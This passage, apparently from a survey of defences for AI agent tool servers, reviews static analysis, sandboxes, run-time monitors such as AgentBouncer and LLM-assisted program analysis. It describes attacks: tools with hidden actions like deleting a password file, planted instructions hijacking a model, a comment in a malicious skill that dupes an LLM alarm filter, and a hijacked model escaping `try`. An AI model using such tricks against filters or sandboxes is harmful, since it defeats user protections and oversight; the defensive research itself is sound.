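The prototype analyses tool servers written in Rust. It uses Paralegal, a dataflow analyser by Adam, Zech and colleagues (*Paralegal*, 2025). Paralegal builds a graph of how a program's values depend on one another and searches it for paths. Like an abstract interpreter, it considers all possible runs, assumes that either branch of a condition may execute, and errs towards including false dependencies rather than omitting real ones. The list of effects in a synopsis also resembles the effect sets in the analysis of the upload tool.

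Paralegal guarantees that its graph contains every real dependency, but only for Rust code without `unsafe` blocks, in which the compiler relaxes some of its checks. Paralegal's developers recommend using it to find bugs, not to prove that a program is secure.

Tiffany, Agvanian and colleagues argue in *We Need to Talk About the Actual Guarantees of Rust-based Systems* (2026) that the exception for `unsafe` code covers more programs than it may seem to, because most Rust programs use libraries that contain `unsafe` blocks. Even correct library code can break an analyser's assumptions. The researchers confirmed that such code can make the analyser Flowistry, whose technique Paralegal builds on, miss data flows.

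Static analysis could also miss an effect because of how a tool reports its usage. Suppose `metrics.send` only adds the record to a queue, and a background task that started with the server sends the queued records once a minute. Neither `write_file` nor any function it calls then makes the network call, so an analysis that starts from `write_file` could leave it out of the synopsis. To avoid this, the analyser would have to include background tasks or treat adding to the queue as a network send.

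### Six decisions under four protections

Adam and colleagues tested the prototype on `developer`, an existing MCP server with tools for editing files and running shell commands. They wrote three scenarios, each with an intended variant that a protection should allow and a harmful one that it should block:

- **Saving a key.** A user asks the agent to test a connection, save an API key in the project's `.env` file and add instructions to `.bashrc`. In the harmful variant, the model guesses the wrong folder and saves the key there.
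- **Secret code.** A user works on an open-source library and a company's private application through the same server. In the harmful variant, the server sends out undisclosed usage data.
- **Publishing.** The agent copies a `.env` file into a project and later publishes the project on GitHub. The file contains an API key in the harmful variant and only a debugging setting in the intended one.

The researchers recorded sessions with two small Claude models and no protection, then replayed the messages under each protection. This tested every protection on the same tool calls, so chance differences in the models' behaviour could not affect the result. However, a recorded agent can't respond to a refusal by trying another tool, as a live one might.

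| Protection | Saving a key | Secret code | Publishing | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 3 of 6 |
| One sandbox around the server | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 3 of 6 |
| Static analysis alone | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 5 of 6 |
| Static analysis with small sandboxes | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 6 of 6 |

The single sandbox scored no better than no protection, though it made different mistakes. It stopped the model from saving the key in the wrong folder, but it also blocked the change to `.bashrc` that the user had asked for, because its fixed policy protects such files. It let through the usage data and the published key because the policy did not block the network.

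Static analysis alone made one mistake. In the intended variant of the first scenario, it found that the tool could write files but could not determine which ones, so the client refused every write. With the small sandboxes, the client could allow the call and let the sandbox check the path.

The two methods therefore do different jobs. The analysis finds which kinds of effect a tool can have, including any that no test has triggered, and checks that each one has a guard. Once the path or address is known, the guard decides whether to allow the call. The case study *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) likewise observes that a check can enforce only what its available information allows.

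A more precise static analysis can make the sandbox unnecessary for a tool that checks the resolved path itself, as the repaired upload tool does. `write_file` does not make this check.

### How much the experiment shows

Six correct decisions are weak evidence. A protection that is wrong on 39% of randomly drawn cases would still get six out of six about once in 20 attempts. The researchers also wrote these cases to illustrate the problems their design addresses, so they are not a random sample. Adam and colleagues call the results preliminary.

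The comparison also gave some protections better policies than others. The prototype gets a policy for each prompt from an oracle, a stand-in for whatever would write policies in a real system, while the single sandbox had one fixed policy. In the publishing scenario, the oracle's policy depends on whether the `.env` file contains a secret, which the code analysis does not determine. With the oracle's policy for each session, the sandbox might have made all six decisions correctly, at least if each project had its own copy of the server. The experiment did not test this, so it is unclear how much of the improvement from three to five correct decisions came from analysing the code.

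The score of five may also overstate how well static analysis did. If the other two scenarios had limited writes to one folder, as the example policy does, static analysis alone would probably have refused the intended writes there too. In the publishing scenario, it refused all shell commands, including harmless ones, once the session contained the key. The table counts that as one correct decision. The combination can instead hide the `.env` file from the command, so the agent can still publish the rest of the project.

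### What the design requires

Developers have to edit their tools to add the sandboxes. They have a reason to, since clients will otherwise refuse many calls, but many of the thousands of MCP servers have no active developer to do the work.

The client also needs proof that the server is running the code that was analysed. The tool's developers run the analysis themselves and the server supplies the result, so a dishonest server could send a synopsis of different code. For a remote server, Adam and colleagues propose remote attestation, in which special hardware certifies which program is running, but attestation is not among the components they list for their prototype. For a local server, the client could compare the program's hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, with that of the analysed version. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) uses a hash this way to identify one exact release of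 a server, including its dependencies.

The analysis of Rust code stops where the tool starts another program, so shell commands need separate treatment. The prototype runs each command under `try`, a tool that Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues describe in *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try* (2026), although analysing the command itself could also help. `try` keeps the command's file changes in a temporary layer, so the prototype can check them against the policy before they reach the real files. The prototype cannot undo a network request, so a proxy allows requests only to listed domains. A domain list cannot separate reading a public post from publishing one, because both can use the same domain.

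`try` is meant for accidents, not for programs that deliberately try to escape it. But Adam and colleagues want protection even when an attacker has taken control of the model through planted instructions. Such a model could write a shell command to get around `try`, and the experiment did not test this.

The choice of programming language may be the largest obstacle. Adam and colleagues expect soundness to be much harder to achieve in Python and JavaScript, which many tool servers use, and expect more harmless calls to be refused as a result. In *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026), a different static analyser detected risky capabilities in both Python servers in a small test set but in none of the seven JavaScript servers. Running the servers in a sandbox and watching their behaviour revealed risky capabilities in all nine. The servers were deliberately vulnerable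 and the result concerns only one tool, but it shows how far coverage can differ between languages.

### A larger test of run-time protections

*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) compares run-time protections on a much larger scale. Joos and Pradel combined 85 harmful goals, such as stealing credentials, with four ways of attacking a coding agent to make 340 attacks. In one group, a tool does what its description promises but also carries out a hidden action, much like `write_file`.

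AgentBouncer intercepts system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system. It allows routine calls by fixed rules and sends the others to a language model, which judges whether each is safe and necessary for the user's task. Of the 340 attacks, 338 succeeded without protection and 36 (10.6%) succeeded with AgentBouncer. In runs without an attack, the agent solved about 73% of its programming tasks, roughly as many as without protection. AgentBouncer added an average of 47 seconds per task.

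One of the malicious tools checks whether a patch file is valid and then silently deletes a system file containing password data. The protections handled it differently:

| Protection | What happened |
|---|---|
| Handwritten rules for tool calls | No rule matched the attack, and the rules refused seven harmless calls |
| Language model that checks each tool call | It refused 31 of 39 harmless calls, so the agent never used the malicious tool |
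| Monitor that reacts to events | It recognised the deletion, but only after the file was gone |
| AgentBouncer | It blocked the deletion, and the agent finished its task |

The handwritten rules are static in that they are fixed in advance, but they examine only the text of each call. None of the protections analyses the tool's code, so the study doesn't show how well synopses would work. A synopsis of the patch checker should list a file deletion, which checking a patch doesn't require, so the client could refuse the tool before its first call.

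That would work only if the analyser recognised the deletion, which a malicious author may have disguised. *AgentTrap* (2026) tested static scanners on 91 tasks with malicious skills, and the best scanner other than the paper's own flagged only 50. AgentBouncer intercepts the deletion however the author wrote the code, because the program must still request it from the operating system. But AgentBouncer's language model must then judge that request correctly, and 36 attacks still succeeded.

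## Experiments that join language models to static analysers

AgentBouncer uses a language model to judge a program's requests while the program runs. Researchers have also tried three main ways of using models in static analysis. The model can carry out the analysis itself, supply judgements that a fixed algorithm combines, or write code that an analyser checks. A model may return anything, so its answers are not guaranteed to be correct. An analysis that uses them is sound only if something else checks each answer, or if a wrong answer can at worst add false alarms.

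### Models as abstract interpreters

A model could write out the short steps of the upload tool's interval analysis as text. Mitchell, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Formally Reason as Abstract Interpreters for Program Analysis?*, tested whether models get such steps right. They translated 22 C programs from a verification competition into a simple language and marked every position in the code. The model had to give an interval for each variable at each position, and an existing verifier checked whether the intervals were sound.

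The researchers compared two ways of prompting. In the compositional strategy, the model works through the program statement by statement and repeats each loop, with widening, until the loop's summary stops changing. In the equation strategy, the model first writes one equation per position, such as X = F(X) for the upload loop, then solves the equations with a worklist, a list of positions whose summaries may still change. After updating a position, it adds every position that depends on it to the list.

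Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best of the four models in the main test, gave sound intervals throughout 20 of the 22 programs with the compositional strategy and 15 with the equations. GPT-4o did so for 13 and 8, respectively. The main difficulty was solving the equations rather than writing them, since GPT-4o wrote entirely correct ones for 19 programs. While solving them, models skipped widening, applied operations in the wrong order, or kept returning settled positions to the worklist. An ordinary program can solve such equations without these mistakes.

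Some mistakes are harmless, as when Gemini restricted the interval [0, 0] to values of at most 9 and got [0, 9], which is too wide but still sound. But a single interval that is too narrow can hide a violation. In one program GPT-4o was right at 8 of 9 positions, which isn't enough to prove that the program follows a policy if the ninth is just before a file deletion. The scores also ignore precision, so a model that answered "any number" everywhere would have received a perfect score.

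Mitchell and colleagues tried two stronger models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, on four of the harder programs. Both models gave sound intervals at every position in three of them. On the fourth, which has six nested loops, the best run gave sound intervals at 31 of 33 positions, but the same model did so at only 8 with the other strategy.

All of these models are now old. Newer tests measure somewhat different things, but they also show that models have trouble with long programs and long calculations. In *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces*, Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues gave 14 models 500 C verification tasks. Most models reliably confirmed properties that hold, but their ability to detect violations varied widely and fell sharply as programs got longer. For policy checking, missing a violation is more dangerous than failing to confirm a property that holds,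 because the faulty program then appears compliant.

*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, 2026) tested whether models can execute programs by following formal rules supplied in the prompt, including altered ones. The best systems reached 35% on long executions. This result is relevant to abstract interpretation, which also runs a program under unusual rules. In a follow-up, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) point out that the benchmark required models to write out long traces, so the low scores don't show how well models handle simpler tasks.

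None of these tests repeats the interval experiment with current models, which might solve all 22 programs. Even a perfect score would not prove soundness, because it would cover only those 22 programs.

### Guesses that a program can check

It is much easier to check a loop summary than to find one. The analysis of the upload loop looked for an X with X = F(X), but for soundness a weaker condition is enough:

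F(X) ⊑ X

This means the starting value, and every value one more pass can produce, lies inside X. If a model proposes [0, 3] for `n`, the checker computes F([0, 3]) = [0, 3] and accepts. If it proposes [0, 2], the checker computes F([0, 2]) = [0, 3] and rejects the proposal, because [0, 3] does not lie inside [0, 2]. The checker needs only one pass and no widening, and it doesn't matter how the model arrived at its guess.

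The check also rejects some true guesses, such as [0, 3] for the upload counter `c`, unless the model also proposes `c` = `n` and the checker can record this relation. A model can help most by finding the right relation, because a person or a program may have to try many before one works.

*Quokka* (2025) evaluates nine models on proposing loop invariants, which are facts that hold before and after every pass through a loop. A verifier uses an invariant only after proving it. The invariant must also speed up the rest of the proof. For example, "`c` is a whole number" is true but doesn't help prove a limit on uploads. The benchmark separated strong models from weak ones, and all had considerable room for improvement on hard programs.

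A model can also help build the analyser. In *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025), a model writes transfer functions, and a verifier must prove each one sound. The proof must cover the infinitely many summaries the function could receive, and the model's code often contains errors that prevent verification from starting. But once the verifier has proved a function sound, the analyser can use it on any number of programs without the model.

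### Judgements about evidence

Some questions have no such checker. Suppose a program parses a payment request with a third-party library whose source code is unavailable. A sound analyser would have to assume the library may do anything. A person would read the library's documentation and search for known security flaws, and a language model can do the same.

Mitchell and Wang (2026), in *Agentic Interpretation*, propose a way to organise such work. A person or a model first divides the question into claims, each about one part of the program or about how several parts work together. For each claim, the system records a pair: the strength of the evidence for it and the strength of the evidence against it. Both parts have three possible values:

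none ⊑ weak ⊑ strong

The join takes the higher value on each side. For example, joining (weak, none) with (none, strong) gives (weak, strong), which means weak evidence for the claim and strong evidence against it.

A worklist algorithm takes the next part from its list and gives the model the relevant code, the overall goal and the current evidence on related claims. The model returns a new pair for each claim, and the algorithm joins it to the old one. If this changes the pair, the algorithm adds the parts that depend on it to the list. Some of these dependencies run from the whole to its components, so a problem with the whole can lead to a closer look at one component.

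Mitchell and Wang illustrate this with an invented payment handler. It parses a request, verifies its signature and passes on the account, recipient and amount, and two of its libraries have no available source. The run takes twelve steps:

| Claim | After step 6 | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| The parser returns safe data | (weak, none) | (weak, strong) |
| The signature check covers everything that matters | (none, weak) | (none, strong) |
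| The components together let only safe data through | (none, weak) | (none, strong) |
| The whole handler is safe | (none, weak) | (none, strong) |

The model reads the parser's documentation and finds nothing wrong. It then examines the payment code, which uses the parsed fields without checking them. The combined claim now looks doubtful, so the algorithm returns to the parser to check more specifically whether an attacker can add unexpected fields to the data. The model finds a security advisory that describes such a flaw in this version of the library. The last two steps change nothing, so the list is empty and the run ends.

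The run must end because the lattice has finite height. A pair can rise at most four times, from (none, none) to (strong, strong), so the seven claims in the example allow at most 28 changes. The run makes 11. The proof also assumes that the number of claims is bounded, that the system never withdraws a claim and that every call to the model returns.

The analysis is not guaranteed to be sound, because a pair summarises evidence and, unlike an interval, does not bound what the program can do. If the model had missed the advisory, the algorithm would still have stopped, perhaps with only weak evidence against the handler. The result can also depend on the order of the steps, whereas in classical dataflow analysis the order affects only the running time.

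Another disadvantage of joining here is that if the model wrongly records strong support for a claim, later steps can add evidence against the claim but cannot remove the support. Mitchell and Wang suggest allowing a limited number of corrections, or restarting the affected claims after each complete run.

The proposal would also record how reliable each piece of evidence is, from the model's unsupported opinion to a fact that a tool or a person has checked. The system would keep the strongest evidence at each level of reliability separately, so that a strong opinion and a weak checked fact could not combine into a strong checked fact. An operator could then ignore everything below the top level. The proposal has not been implemented yet, so nobody knows how often the model's judgements would be right.

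### Dismissing alarms

A more common use of a model's judgement is to filter an analyser's alarms. In the earlier example, a sound analyser raises about 89 alarms on 1,000 skill scripts, and 10 of them are real. If a model dismisses 90% of the false alarms and has a 5% chance of wrongly dismissing each real one, the operator has about 17 alarms left to read, and more than half of them are real.

This saves a lot of work, but if the model's mistakes are independent, there is a 40% chance that it has dismissed at least one of the ten violations. The analyser has still proved that the 911 scripts without an alarm comply. The 70 or so scripts that the model cleared are only probably compliant, so an operator who mixes the two groups has no guarantee for either.

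The error rate may be much higher in practice. TaintP2X's filter appears to have discarded 17 of 95 real findings. An attacker can also target the filter by adding a comment to a malicious skill, claiming that the company's security team has approved the upload. The analyser ignores comments, but this one may lead the model to discard a real finding.

*When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that models usually see only part of a program, so their conclusions rest on assumptions about the rest. A model might dismiss an alarm about a deletion because "the callers check the folder first". If the model has to state this assumption, the analyser can keep the analysis sound by examining every caller and removing the alarm only if all of them make the check.

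*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, 2026) presents a cautious filter called Evident. It classified 151 cases correctly (76%), including 111 false alarms that it dismissed. It dismissed no confirmed bugs, and the cases it got wrong or could not resolve stayed on the list as potential bugs. Even if these cases were a random sample, zero mistakes in 111 dismissals would be compatible with an error rate of up to 2.7%. Evident also found a real vulnerability that both an earlier model-based filter and human reviewers had dismissed. This is good evidence for the tool, but it also means that the human labels such experiments treat as correct are sometimes wrong.

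### Letting the model choose only the level of detail

An analyser can use a model's judgement without checking it if the judgement affects only precision. A program may create millions of objects while it runs, so an analyser puts them into groups and keeps one summary per group. If a group mixes settings objects, which always have a `host` field, with objects that lack one, the analyser raises a false alarm wherever the program reads `host` from the settings. Names in the code often show which objects belong together, and models are good at interpreting names.

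*ABSINT-AI* gives a model this task for JavaScript. The model chooses the groups through a restricted interface, and the analyser computes the summaries by its own rules. A bad choice makes a summary too broad but cannot make the analyser leave out a possible value. In tests that looked for missing or empty values, the system reduced false alarms by up to 34% compared with fixed groupings. *Hallucination-Resilient LLM-Driven Sound and Tunable Static Analysis* (Wei, Zhang and Urban, 2025) applies the same principle to working out which functions a program may call, and reports promising but preliminary results.

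### Warnings as advice to a model that writes code

An analyser can also check code that a language model writes. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) compares seven strategies on three models and three sets of Python tasks. The analysers are Semgrep and Bandit, neither of which is sound.

One of the seven strategies gives the model no guidance, and another, Self-Refine, asks it to criticise its own code without an analyser. Three older methods rewrite finished programs with the help of an analyser. Two new methods run Semgrep after every line. When Semgrep raises a warning, they delete the code from around that line onwards and let the model continue. One gives the model the warning in a code comment, and the other, Steering, adds it to the prompt with a recommended fix.

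Guidance can help only with flaws that the analyser detects. The researchers therefore used a separate test of security for each set of tasks. These are the results for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the strongest of the three models:

| Tasks | Insecure programs that the analysers flagged | Working and secure without guidance | With Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | 4.2% | 31.4% | 34.8% |
| BaxBench | 32.4% | 38.9% | 28.6% |
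| RiskyPy | 93.8% | 52.5% | 64.4% |

The second column covers only programs that worked. Across all three models, the analysers flagged at most 5.6% of the insecure programs on SecEvalPlus. On RiskyPy, they missed 6% to 20% of the insecure programs, although its creators had selected tasks whose solutions these analysers flag.

Steering produced a statistically significant gain on RiskyPy, but Self-Refine reached 63.5% without an analyser. Steering's main advantage over Self-Refine is that it generates less output, 1.7 times as much as unguided generation compared with 18.3 times for Self-Refine. The two weaker models did not gain significantly from any strategy. They could sometimes replace an unsafe XML parser with a safe one, but they often broke the program when they had to remove `eval` and restructure the code around it.

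The security figures for RiskyPy are uncertain because they come from a language model's judgments. Two human experts who labelled 50 of the programs agreed with each other on only 33, and the model agreed with each of them slightly more often than that.

On BaxBench, the loss comes mostly from one warning. The tasks require a server to accept connections from outside its container, and a Semgrep rule flags the setting that allows this. Although the prompt included an instruction to ignore any recommendation that conflicted with the task, the models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases. This made the server unreachable, whereas a developer who ignored the false alarm would still have working code.

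If a sound analyser proves that a program complies with a policy, the proof holds however many attempts the model needed. With an unsound analyser, repeated attempts can favour programs whose flaws the analyser cannot detect. On RiskyPy, the four strategies that gave models the analyser's warnings significantly increased the share of working programs without a warning in all 12 comparisons, but the share that was both working and secure rose significantly in only 2.

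A sound analyser would not have prevented the failure on BaxBench either, because an unreachable server satisfies almost any security policy. Developers still need to test that the program works.

### Documentation and intent

The BaxBench warning was false because of a requirement in the task description, which Semgrep does not read. A model can read it, and Lunghi and colleagues suggest letting the model either fix a problem or use the specification to justify the flagged code. Accepting such a justification without a check would dismiss another alarm and bring back the same risk. If the developer instead states in the policy that the server may accept outside connections, the analyser can stop raising the false alarm and still prove the rest.

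For a library without source code, a model could read the documentation and propose the summary "network send to `api.example.com`". This is far more useful than top, but it may be out of date. If the harness controls the network, it can block the library from contacting any other host. A wrong summary would then cause a refused connection instead of a leak to an unlisted host.
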